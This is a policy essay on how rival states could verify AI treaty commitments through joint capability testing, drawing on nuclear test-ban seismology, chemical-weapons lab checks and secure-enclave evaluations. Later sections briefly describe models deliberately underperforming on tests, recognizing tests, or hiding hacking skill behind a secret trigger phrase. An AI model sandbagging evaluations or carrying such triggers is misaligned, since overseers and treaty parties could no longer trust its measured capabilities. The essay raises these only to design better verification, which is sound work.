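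A mixed team, by contrast, assumes that nobody is neutral. In the earlier example, a model scored 41 when A tested it and 62 when B did, with a trigger at 50. If testers from both countries work in the same room and agree beforehand on the tasks and the computing budget, B's testers can keep improving the prompts until the budget runs out. They then can't complain that A stopped early. A's testers see every successful attempt, so they can't say that B invented it. If the model reaches 62 in front of both, that counts as its score. A low score also becomes more convincing, because the people with the most reason to find a dangerous ability have tried and failed.

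The mixed team still depends on A supplying its real model for the test, and it brings foreign specialists closer to A's secrets than any other arrangement. Even so, it seems the most promising of the seven candidates for the measurement that decides whether stricter verification is triggered. A's own institute would supply the model, and a secretariat or a third country's institute would act as referee. National agencies could continue routine testing of released models, where the other side can repeat the tests. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered the other's testers access to an unreleased model.

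## How adversaries have built shared measurements before

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than three decades trying to agree on how to measure each other's nuclear tests. Each expected the other to cheat if it could, and neither trusted the other's reported results. After several failures, they accepted each other's instruments.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) recounts that President Eisenhower wanted scientists to settle the technical facts before diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he eventually agreed to send some.

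The experts had little trouble with tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, because those tests produce radioactive debris or sound waves that travel a long way. From a distance, though, a well-buried explosion shows up only as seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The accepted way to tell the two apart was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations.

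According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Western experts pointed out that a host country could swap a few wires in its instruments to make an upward movement register as a downward one. They therefore refused to rely on stations that the suspected country ran itself.

The delegations also disagreed about the size of the network. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion, equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

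This agreement relied on data from one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. The experts also did not settle what would happen when the network could not identify an event. The West wanted an automatic inspection, and the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

The experts probably agreed more easily because they had so little data to argue about. American and Chinese scientists could write a similar joint report on AI testing within months, but their agreement could break down just as quickly.

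### New data and two national equations

The United States exploded several more devices underground in October 1958, and in January 1959 it told the Soviet Union that small tests would be much harder to identify than the experts had thought. The network would reach its 90% target at about 20 kilotons instead of five. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records an American scientist telling officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test. The British prime minister told the House of Commons that the new data threw doubt on the proposed system (UK Parliament, 1959).

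Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. When the experts met again in November 1959, the head of the Soviet delegation treated the 1958 report almost like a binding contract. His colleagues objected that the American seismograph did not exactly match the one in the report. The Americans replied that no existing seismograph matched it, including the Soviet ones.

The two sides then drew different conclusions from the same recordings. Seismologists describe the strength of an event by its magnitude, a scale on which one extra point means waves ten times as large. For the biggest American test, the Soviet scientists left out stations at distances where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and calculated a magnitude of 5.1. The Americans used every station and got 4.8. Each side also fitted its own equation for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

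- United States: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The equations agree at about 45 kilotons, but at one kiloton they differ by 0.55. That difference mattered because small earthquakes are common. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton test, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

An equation that seismologists published for Nevada in 1981 gives a one-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' figures. This is partly luck, since the scientists were also arguing about which magnitude scale to use, but it suggests that each side had erred in the direction its government preferred.

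The meeting ended with three separate national statements. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. He found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists were arguing in bad faith. This suggests that a mixed team of AI testers won't necessarily agree just because its members are scientists.

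The experts could have avoided part of this quarrel by deciding which stations to count and how to fit the line before they saw the data. The 1958 report also had no procedure for revising its findings, so new evidence looked like an attack on the agreement. AI testers can avoid both problems by agreeing on the rules before anyone runs the model and setting dates on which either side may propose changes.

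The quarrel led the US Defense Department to increase funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, and American seismologists set up about 125 stations with standard equipment around the world. By the late 1960s they could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963, the argument had narrowed to how many suspicious events each side could inspect on the other's territory. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

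The governments were really arguing about what chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union from testing in secret. Seismologists could not answer that, but they could estimate how many events inspectors would have to choose from. In 1962, American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were 12, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 25% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 58% chance with seven. If two of the 12 were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 45% with three inspections and 85% with seven. Inspectors could do better by picking the most suspicious events, but the governments would still have to judge whether the chance of exposure was high enough.

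The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ended up banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests without inspections. They left out underground tests, and over the next three decades countries carried out more than 1,500 of them.

An AI treaty that covered only released models and large data centers would leave a similar gap, because developers could continue their most worrying work on internal models.

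### How one constant made legal tests look illegal

The next agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. Seismologists could easily detect explosions of that size, but they had to calculate the yield from the waves:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The constant a depends on the rock beneath the test site. The *Executive Summary* of a report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1988) explains that the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The cold, stable rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, carries the waves well, so an explosion there produces a higher magnitude than one of the same size in Nevada.

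Richards and Zavales give equations that seismologists later worked out for the two sites:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a 100-kiloton device at Semipalatinsk, well within the limit. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.95. An American analyst who uses the Nevada equation calculates the logarithm of the yield as (5.95 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.51, so the legal test appears to have a yield of about 320 kilotons, more than twice the limit.

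American officials had known about the problem since the mid-1960s, when the Nevada equation gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. In 1977 the government began subtracting 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, say that the evidence at the time supported a correction of at least 0.40. Using two separate methods, they arrived at about 0.45. The table applies each correction to the 100-kiloton test.

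| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95 | 320 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 5.75 | 180 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 5.55 | 103 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | 89 kilotons |

With the official correction, the legal test still looks like a violation. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Air Force's scientific panel had recommended a low correction to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This made the US less likely to miss a violation but more likely to make a false accusation. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

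The Office of Technology Assessment found that yield estimates for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could exceed the 150-kiloton limit. When it applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to be above the limit. Random error would produce this result if both countries often tested close to the limit.

Combining methods reduces random error. If one method is accurate to within a factor of 2, three independent ones together are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But more measurements don't help if they all use the same wrong constant. AI testers could make the same mistake by running ten hacking tests with the same poor tools, which would make all ten scores and their average too low.

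Seismologists can remove the shared error by calibration. If they know the true yield of a few explosions at a site, they can work out the constant for that site. Under the treaty, each side would reveal the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. As a result, the two sides did not exchange the data, which would have made the measurements more accurate, until June 1988.

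An early clue came in 1960, when the Soviet Union reported that 660 tons of conventional explosive in Kyrgyzstan had produced waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter did not accept the claim, because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales think the claim was about right. Latter's caution was reasonable, but the Americans couldn't use even an honest Soviet measurement without a way to check it.

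### The Joint Verification Experiment

Private scientists took seismic measurements inside the Soviet Union before American officials did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site. Soviet scientists set off conventional explosions of known size nearby to calibrate the measurements.

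At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed that each would explode a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured the yield. The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk in September. President Reagan said the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept an American instrument called CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

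CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a second hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and electronic equipment measures how quickly the cable shortens. A more powerful explosion crushes the cable faster, so scientists can calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The Soviet team used its own equipment to measure the shock wave, and Soviet seismologists also recorded the Nevada explosion from a distance.

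For the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the distant Soviet stations had measured 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and they were probably right. CORRTEX is accurate only to within a factor of about 1.3, so a reading of 163 kilotons could mean a true yield as low as 125. But the United States had for years treated similar uncertainty about Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

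The experiment gave each side a close-range measurement to compare with its recordings made from far away, and let weapons scientists see the other side's equipment in use. Participants quoted in *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, thought meeting one another mattered more than the technical results.

The treaty's 1990 protocol, which set the detailed verification rules, allowed both kinds of measurement. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave at the site and use designated seismic stations in the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site. Neither side could set off more than 35 kilotons in a very large cavity without agreeing on special checks, because a cavity can muffle the seismic waves. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty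 in September 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

The protocol also kept the calibration up to date. In each of the first five years, if a country planned fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, the other side could still measure two of its largest tests that year. An AI treaty could copy this by letting each side help test the other's two strongest models every year, whether or not either model was close to the trigger for stricter verification.

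For AI, the closest equivalent to an explosion of known size is a model that both sides can examine freely. Suppose American and Chinese testers run the same 100 hacking tasks on ten open-weight models, and the American scores are always 7 to 11 points higher, with an average of 9. If the Chinese testers later get a score of 44 from a secret model, the American testers would expect to get about 53 from it themselves. If a score of 50 triggers stricter verification, both sides would know that the Chinese score of 44 didn't show the model was safely below the threshold.

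This correction would be reliable only for secret models that resemble the open ones. A stronger model might benefit more from the Americans' tools, making the gap larger than 9 points. The testers would then repeat the mistake of the analysts who applied Nevada's constant to Kazakhstan.

### Who supplies the data and who judges

Another group, the Group of Scientific Experts, had been meeting at the disarmament talks in Geneva since 1976 to design a worldwide seismic network in preparation for a complete ban on nuclear tests. It had held 40 sessions by March 1995, according to the Conference on Disarmament. Its mandate did not include judging whether the network would be good enough to verify a ban. Scientists from rival countries could therefore work on the design without first agreeing on how much uncertainty to accept, which the negotiators had failed to do in 1963.

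The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984, scientists in 37 countries exchanged short summaries of the signals they had recorded. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings, which four centers processed, including one in Moscow and one near Washington. The third trial began in 1995 with a single international center. Richards and Zavales describe a plan for this trial that called for only about 50 stations and arrays, but its designers expected them to detect smaller events than the much larger network of the 1950s. Diplomats negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could therefore adopt a system that scientists had already tested.

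The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets out what the monitoring stations and the international data center must do. The center, in Vienna, collects recordings and sends them to every member state, along with lists of the events it has found. It can filter out events that look natural, but member states decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Once the treaty is in force, a state can request an inspection, which will go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. This is a compromise between the automatic inspections and the vetoes proposed in 1958.

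Because every government receives the recordings, none has to trust the center's interpretation. Governments can still disagree about details such as the size of an explosion. After North Korea's test in September 2017, the South Korean government estimated a yield of about 50 kilotons, while the Norwegian institute NORSAR estimated about 250. Nobody outside North Korea had a known yield from the site to calibrate such estimates. But the experts all agreed that there had been a large explosion, which is what they would need to establish to verify a test ban.

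The treaty is not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but the network operates. This is encouraging for AI because it shows that rivals can share measurements before they accept the obligations those measurements are meant to check.

An international secretariat could do a similar job for AI by publishing scores without accusing anyone. However, it could not send its full records to every government, because the record of a successful cyberattack could help others repeat it.

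Someone also has to decide whether the evidence warrants stricter verification, and the test-ban treaty leaves that decision to a vote. A vote between two rivals could deadlock, so they would have to agree in advance that stricter checks begin automatically once the secretariat reports a score above the trigger. The two governments could still argue about whether anyone had broken their treaty without delaying the inspections.

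### Chemical samples with hidden controls

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the global ban on those weapons, relies on a network of national laboratories that have passed its tests. In each test, the OPCW sends laboratories samples that may contain traces of chemicals related to weapons, and they have about two weeks to identify any that are present. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails. To join the network, a laboratory must do well in three tests in a row, and it must keep taking them to stay in. The network has included laboratories in the United States, Russia and China.

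During an investigation, the OPCW splits each sample and sends coded portions to at least two of these laboratories. It adds control samples, some clean and some spiked with a chemical. The analysts don't know which samples are real, so a laboratory that wanted to please its government would risk reporting a chemical in a clean control. An inspected state can also keep part of each sample for its own analysis.

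This system makes the laboratory results hard to challenge, but it hasn't ended political disputes. In 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in the English town of Salisbury, OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then cast doubt on the result by saying that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW explained that it had put a chemical used to make BZ in a control sample, which is one of the system's safeguards.

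The organization's conclusions are easier to attack when they go beyond chemistry. After an attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, investigators concluded that someone had probably used chlorine as a weapon. Much of the dispute that followed was about how two gas cylinders got to where investigators found them, which no laboratory test could have settled. A leaked internal assessment disagreed with the official explanation, and Russia and Syria cited it to reject the whole report.

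AI testers could take similar exams. An examiner could give them several models, including one that its developers had trained to hide a hacking skill, and see who found it. Testers who reported skills that a model didn't have would fail. Governments would then have some evidence of a tester's ability, whatever the tester's nationality.

Splitting the sample is much harder with AI. A chemical laboratory needs only a few drops, which reveal little about the rest of a factory, but a laboratory testing an AI model would need remote access to the model or a complete copy of it.

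### Air pollution across the Iron Curtain

European countries faced a less dangerous version of the problem in the 1970s. Scientists in Scandinavia believed that sulfur from foreign power stations was making the region's lakes acidic, and the governments of the countries with those power stations had little reason to agree. In 1977, countries from both sides of the Iron Curtain began a joint measurement program called EMEP, two years before they signed a treaty on air pollution.

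National institutes ran the monitoring stations using common methods. A Norwegian laboratory regularly sent identical samples to the national laboratories and compared their results, so a country whose instruments read too low would stand out. Centers in Oslo and Moscow used weather data to calculate where the pollution had come from, so the Soviet Union helped analyze the data as well as being monitored.

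The program also let countries keep some secrets. A 1985 agreement required them to cut by 30% either their total sulfur emissions or the amount that crossed their borders. The Soviet Union could report the amount crossing its western border without revealing what each industrial region emitted.

Washington and Beijing could easily copy the twin centers by having a team in each capital analyze the same test records. Getting evidence without the other country's cooperation would be harder. The wind carried evidence of each country's emissions to its neighbors, but an internal AI model may leave no trace abroad.

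### Where AI is harder to measure

An explosion has a true yield, even if nobody knows it exactly. Scientists can estimate it from the shock wave, distant seismic waves or radioactive debris, and if the methods disagree, at least one must be wrong. AI capability has no common unit, so two careful tests can disagree without either being wrong, as happened with tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The parties would have to define the capability before they could calibrate tests of it.

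Unlike rock, an AI model could also behave differently when tested. A state could train its model to fail a test, and the model itself might recognize the test and underperform. Calibrating the test on models that show their full ability would not reveal either problem. The constants for Nevada and Semipalatinsk remained useful for decades, but developers replace their best models every few months, so the results would not stay valid for long.

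In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that AI tests involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons could also leak sensitive knowledge to a rival. They think research on verification methods and shared protocols may be better suited to cooperation. Rivals could therefore practice on harmless tasks first, much as seismologists tested their network on earthquakes.

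The nuclear cases moved slowly, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that AI can follow their example. Daley argues that an AI version of the Group of Scientific Experts could not take two decades, and suggests short testing cycles that might begin with separate national or unofficial exercises. Some unofficial work has started. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which draws on past cooperation to suggest ways of checking AI commitments.

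But much of the delay in the nuclear cases was political. Although American scientists had demonstrated the difference between the test sites by the early 1970s, their government did not accept even half of the correction until 1977. Once the leaders of both countries wanted an experiment, it took place quickly. Within ten months, their scientists had agreed on procedures, moved equipment to each other's test sites and measured two nuclear explosions.

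## Joint testing, and how to protect secrets during it

Friendly governments already test AI models together. They have mostly used public tests and had few secrets to protect, so their testers could discuss their work freely, but they still struggled to get the same scores. Rivals testing an internal model would face the same difficulty while hiding most of their work from each other.

### How friendly testers got different scores

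The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

Shortly before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. They used public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to work together.

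On the mathematics test, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the United States had used the same eight. The teams then read each other's code and transcripts and found that their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

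The institutes deliberately chose different prompts for the reading test. Scores are out of 100, and are higher when a model gives the right answer and lower when it adds anything else.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 |

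Nobody made a mistake this time, yet the American score was 9.4 points above the British one. The American and British teams reported statistical margins of only 0.4 and 0.3 points, because these margins leave out the effect of the tester's choices. If a treaty had set its trigger at 80, one institute would have reported that the model had crossed it, and two would have reported that it hadn't.

A rival state inspecting Singapore's work would have suspected fraud on learning that Singapore had originally reported a mathematics score of 89.9% for a model that really scored 96.2%. The three institutes found the innocent explanation by reading each other's transcripts, which a state protecting a secret model would want to withhold.

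The network's second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and six other members took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The same nine members ran a third exercise on AI agents later that year. Neither list of participants includes the United States.

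UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the two-part test of agents. In the first part, two models were given about 1,500 tasks in nine languages that might lead them to leak sensitive information or assist in fraud. They behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise based on conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99%.

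Two other models acted as judges. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the humans. If the better judge's errors had all been lenient, it would have scored a true pass rate of 40% as 63%.

For the second part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on public hacking benchmarks. They began with identical settings, including ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied them. More randomness in the models' output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, unlike in AISI's later tests of stronger models. A limit that is high enough for one generation of models may therefore be far too low for the next.

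The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and such faults affect 8 to 24 of the 60 failures. Its score is 40% if every task counts, but 43% to 53% if the faulty ones are excluded. If a score of 50% triggered inspections, the choice between these rules could determine whether inspectors are sent. The faulty tasks could still be solved by other routes, so a government could reasonably argue for either rule.

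### The network's 2026 guidance

In July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* separates how testers score answers from how they get the model to produce them. Scoring should always be the same, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. On that view, the three institutes' reading scores measure different things. Parties to a treaty concerned with danger would normally want the highest score, provided the testers had documented how they got it.

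The guidance also warns against tuning prompts on the questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests that testers explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the full set, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the end. Testing under a treaty would therefore require many tasks. With 100 tasks, only about 25 would count towards the final score, and the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 625 final tasks. The network notes that testers with a very large set can tune on a smaller share of it, but somebody would still have to write hundreds of realistic problems and keep them secret.

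Rival states could easily adopt other recommendations. Testers should write down their plan before they see the model, keep full transcripts, run each question several times, and record whether the developer's safeguards were on.

The guidance leaves out much of what a treaty would depend on, including trials with people, expert assessment, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out AI agents, though the network thinks many of the same practices apply to them and plans to work on agents next. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model has recognized a test if its output doesn't mention it. Members also haven't settled how far testers with little money can simplify their tests, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes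 a Canadian proposal that evaluators publish as much as possible but withhold hazardous test material.

Chinese testers can use this guidance without joining the network, and Chinese membership looks unlikely. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation. A separate exercise between the United States and China seems easier to arrange than Chinese membership.

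### What rivals could test together

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI everywhere more powerful, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They therefore favor joint research on verification and shared procedures, although they don't advise against joint infrastructure or testing.

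Joint testing might also teach a rival to get more out of its own models. The American institute got a score for Llama 9.4 points higher than the British institute did, partly by working harder on its prompts. If American testers taught Chinese testers to do that, the Chinese testers could use the same techniques on Chinese models. A first exercise could limit this risk by using published prompting methods.

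Joint research on verification carries some risk, because a participant could plant a hidden flaw in a shared tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. They also point to an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Software for running tests and recording results may also be safe to share, since it reveals little about any particular model.

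The two countries could therefore start by repeating the 2024 pilot with one American and one Chinese open-weight model, harmless tasks and shared transcripts. Carnegie Endowment (2026) more modestly recommends that each country build up its own safety work and that the two exchange limited information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether American and Chinese testers get the same results when they test the same model.

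Rival companies also find joint testing difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models.

Open models are good for practice, but the models that matter most to a treaty are secret. The US-Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues, led by the Safe AI Forum, examines how governments could turn their aims into specific claims that a rival can check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. In a joint test, oversight could mean having inspectors in the room, proof could mean records that are mathematically hard to forge, and infrastructure could mean chips or a building that both sides trust. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

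### Setting up a test of a secret model

In the earlier example, states A and B have a treaty that requires stricter checks once a model completes 50 of 100 agreed tasks. B needs to know that the score of A's internal model is genuine, and A needs to know that nothing except the score gets out. Letting B read the transcripts would reassure B but worry A, while sealing the computer would reassure A but leave B unsure of the score.

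The states would first have to agree on the claim to be tested. A usable claim would be "this model, with these tools and 50 million tokens per attempt, completes at least 50 of the 100 tasks", because "the model is not dangerous" is too vague to test. They should also specify how many attempts count, what happens to broken tasks, and who receives the result. This step needs no new technology, but a badly chosen claim would make the rest pointless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a state could verify a test score perfectly and still not know whether the rule behind it addresses the danger.

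B has to keep the tasks secret so that A can't train its model to fail them. Even a small leak would matter, because if A trained a model with a true score of 54 to fail a tenth of the tasks, its score would drop to about 49, below the trigger. But if the tasks are secret, A will worry that B might swap in easier ones after seeing how the model performs.

A cryptographic hash deals with the second worry. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. B could send A the hash of its task file before the test and reveal the file afterwards, so that A could hash it and check that the two strings match. Hashing is reliable, but it can't show that the tasks were fair. To address that, each state could write half of a large pool of tasks, and a random draw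 could choose the final 100, so that neither could fill the test with its favorites. But A would know its own half in advance, so the treaty would have to require separate scores for the two halves or have a neutral party write the tasks.

A hash can also identify the version of the model being tested. The parties would record the hash of the file containing the model's parameters, along with the hashes of its tools and instructions, which can also affect its score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions to the result in one signed record. If A later claimed that B had tested an old version, the record would show which version B had tested.

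But a fingerprint shows only which file the testers used, not whether it contains A's best model. A might submit a weaker one, or train its best model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The sabotaged model's fingerprint would still be accurate. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms, among the open problems in testing. Keeping the tasks secret helps against a model trained to fail particular questions, but not against one trained to fail a whole subject.

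### Running the test on hardware that both sides trust

If B ran the test on its own computers, it could copy A's model. If A ran it, A could read B's questions or invent a score. The most developed solution is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into.

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number during production. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory with temporary keys that it destroys when it shuts down. It also uses a key derived from the secret number to sign a hash of the software it is running. This signed statement is called an attestation. Before uploading anything, each party can check that the hash in the attestation matches the hash of the software it approved.

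In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reported the first live test in which enclaves kept one organization's proprietary model secret from the owner of the test questions, and kept the questions secret from the model's owner. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions belonged to MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. They came from a reserve set that no model had seen and covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, judged the answers. The Singaporean institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

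Both the developer and the tester may want to hide parts of their code, but hidden code could leak the other side's secrets. Trask and colleagues' system therefore lets each party redact code that uses only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data outside the enclave. No code runs until both parties approve.

The engineers couldn't apply that rule to all of Google's code, because rewriting it with only open functions would have taken too much work. Outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the operating system to check that it matched the published version, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew it couldn't inspect all the code and accepted the arrangement, which seems reasonable for a nonprofit testing a lightweight model with the developer's cooperation.

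China could not reasonably trust the enclave used in this test. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. Here, Google was both the model's developer and the cloud provider, and the chips came from Intel and Nvidia. China would have to believe that the US government could not persuade or order these three American companies to work together against it. American officials would have the same objection to a test on Huawei chips in a Chinese data center.

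Using several brands of chip would help B but hurt A. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could repeat a test on different enclave technologies and choose which results to trust, but a flaw in any one technology could expose the model. Suppose a state's intelligence service has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three technologies. If all three must give the same score, the service has to break all of them to forge the result, and its chance of doing so is 0.1%. But it can steal the model by breaking just one, and it has about a 27% chance of breaking at least one.

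Speed was also a serious obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors and generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 50 million tokens one after another would take more than ten months. Newer graphics chips have enclaves built in, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%. Cloud companies already sell a related service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's version provides a public record of the approved model, software and instructions.

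Model size remains a problem. The Gemini test used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold it, and the connections between them would also need protection. Trask and colleagues describe such a cluster as their next milestone. They also report that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, and two governments would presumably need more of both.

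Rivals could avoid relying on either side's cloud by running the test in the mutually verified data center that Harack and colleagues propose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes such neutral centers, which the parties would build and guard together. The parties could pick chips at random from ordinary stock, cut all outside connections, and jointly destroy the storage drives after the test. They would still have to confirm that the chips contain no hidden circuits. Baker and colleagues list scanning a chip to check its layout against the published design as an open problem.

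The UN board reports that expert estimates for building verification hardware that could satisfy rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices, attached to AI chips, that could guarantee to both parties that only the final result leaves the test.

### Releasing the score and nothing else

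B can't reconstruct A's model from its score, because a score from 0 to 100 contains less than 7 bits of information, while a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter contains 8 trillion. A would probably insist on revealing only a yes-or-no answer to "did it reach 50?", which contains one bit and is all the treaty requires.

Repeated tests could reveal much more. If B could choose a new threshold each time, it could work out the exact score from seven yes-or-no answers. Monthly tests with a fixed threshold would show B roughly when A's models reached it, and perhaps how often A trains new ones. The parties would therefore have to fix the threshold and limit the number of tests, which is easy to write into a treaty.

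Honest mistakes are harder to catch when nobody can see the transcripts. If Singapore's original mathematics test had run in a sealed enclave that released only a score, the result would have been a signed 89.9% with a valid cryptographic attestation. The attestation would have proved that the agreed program ran on the agreed model, but it would not have revealed the fault in the program.

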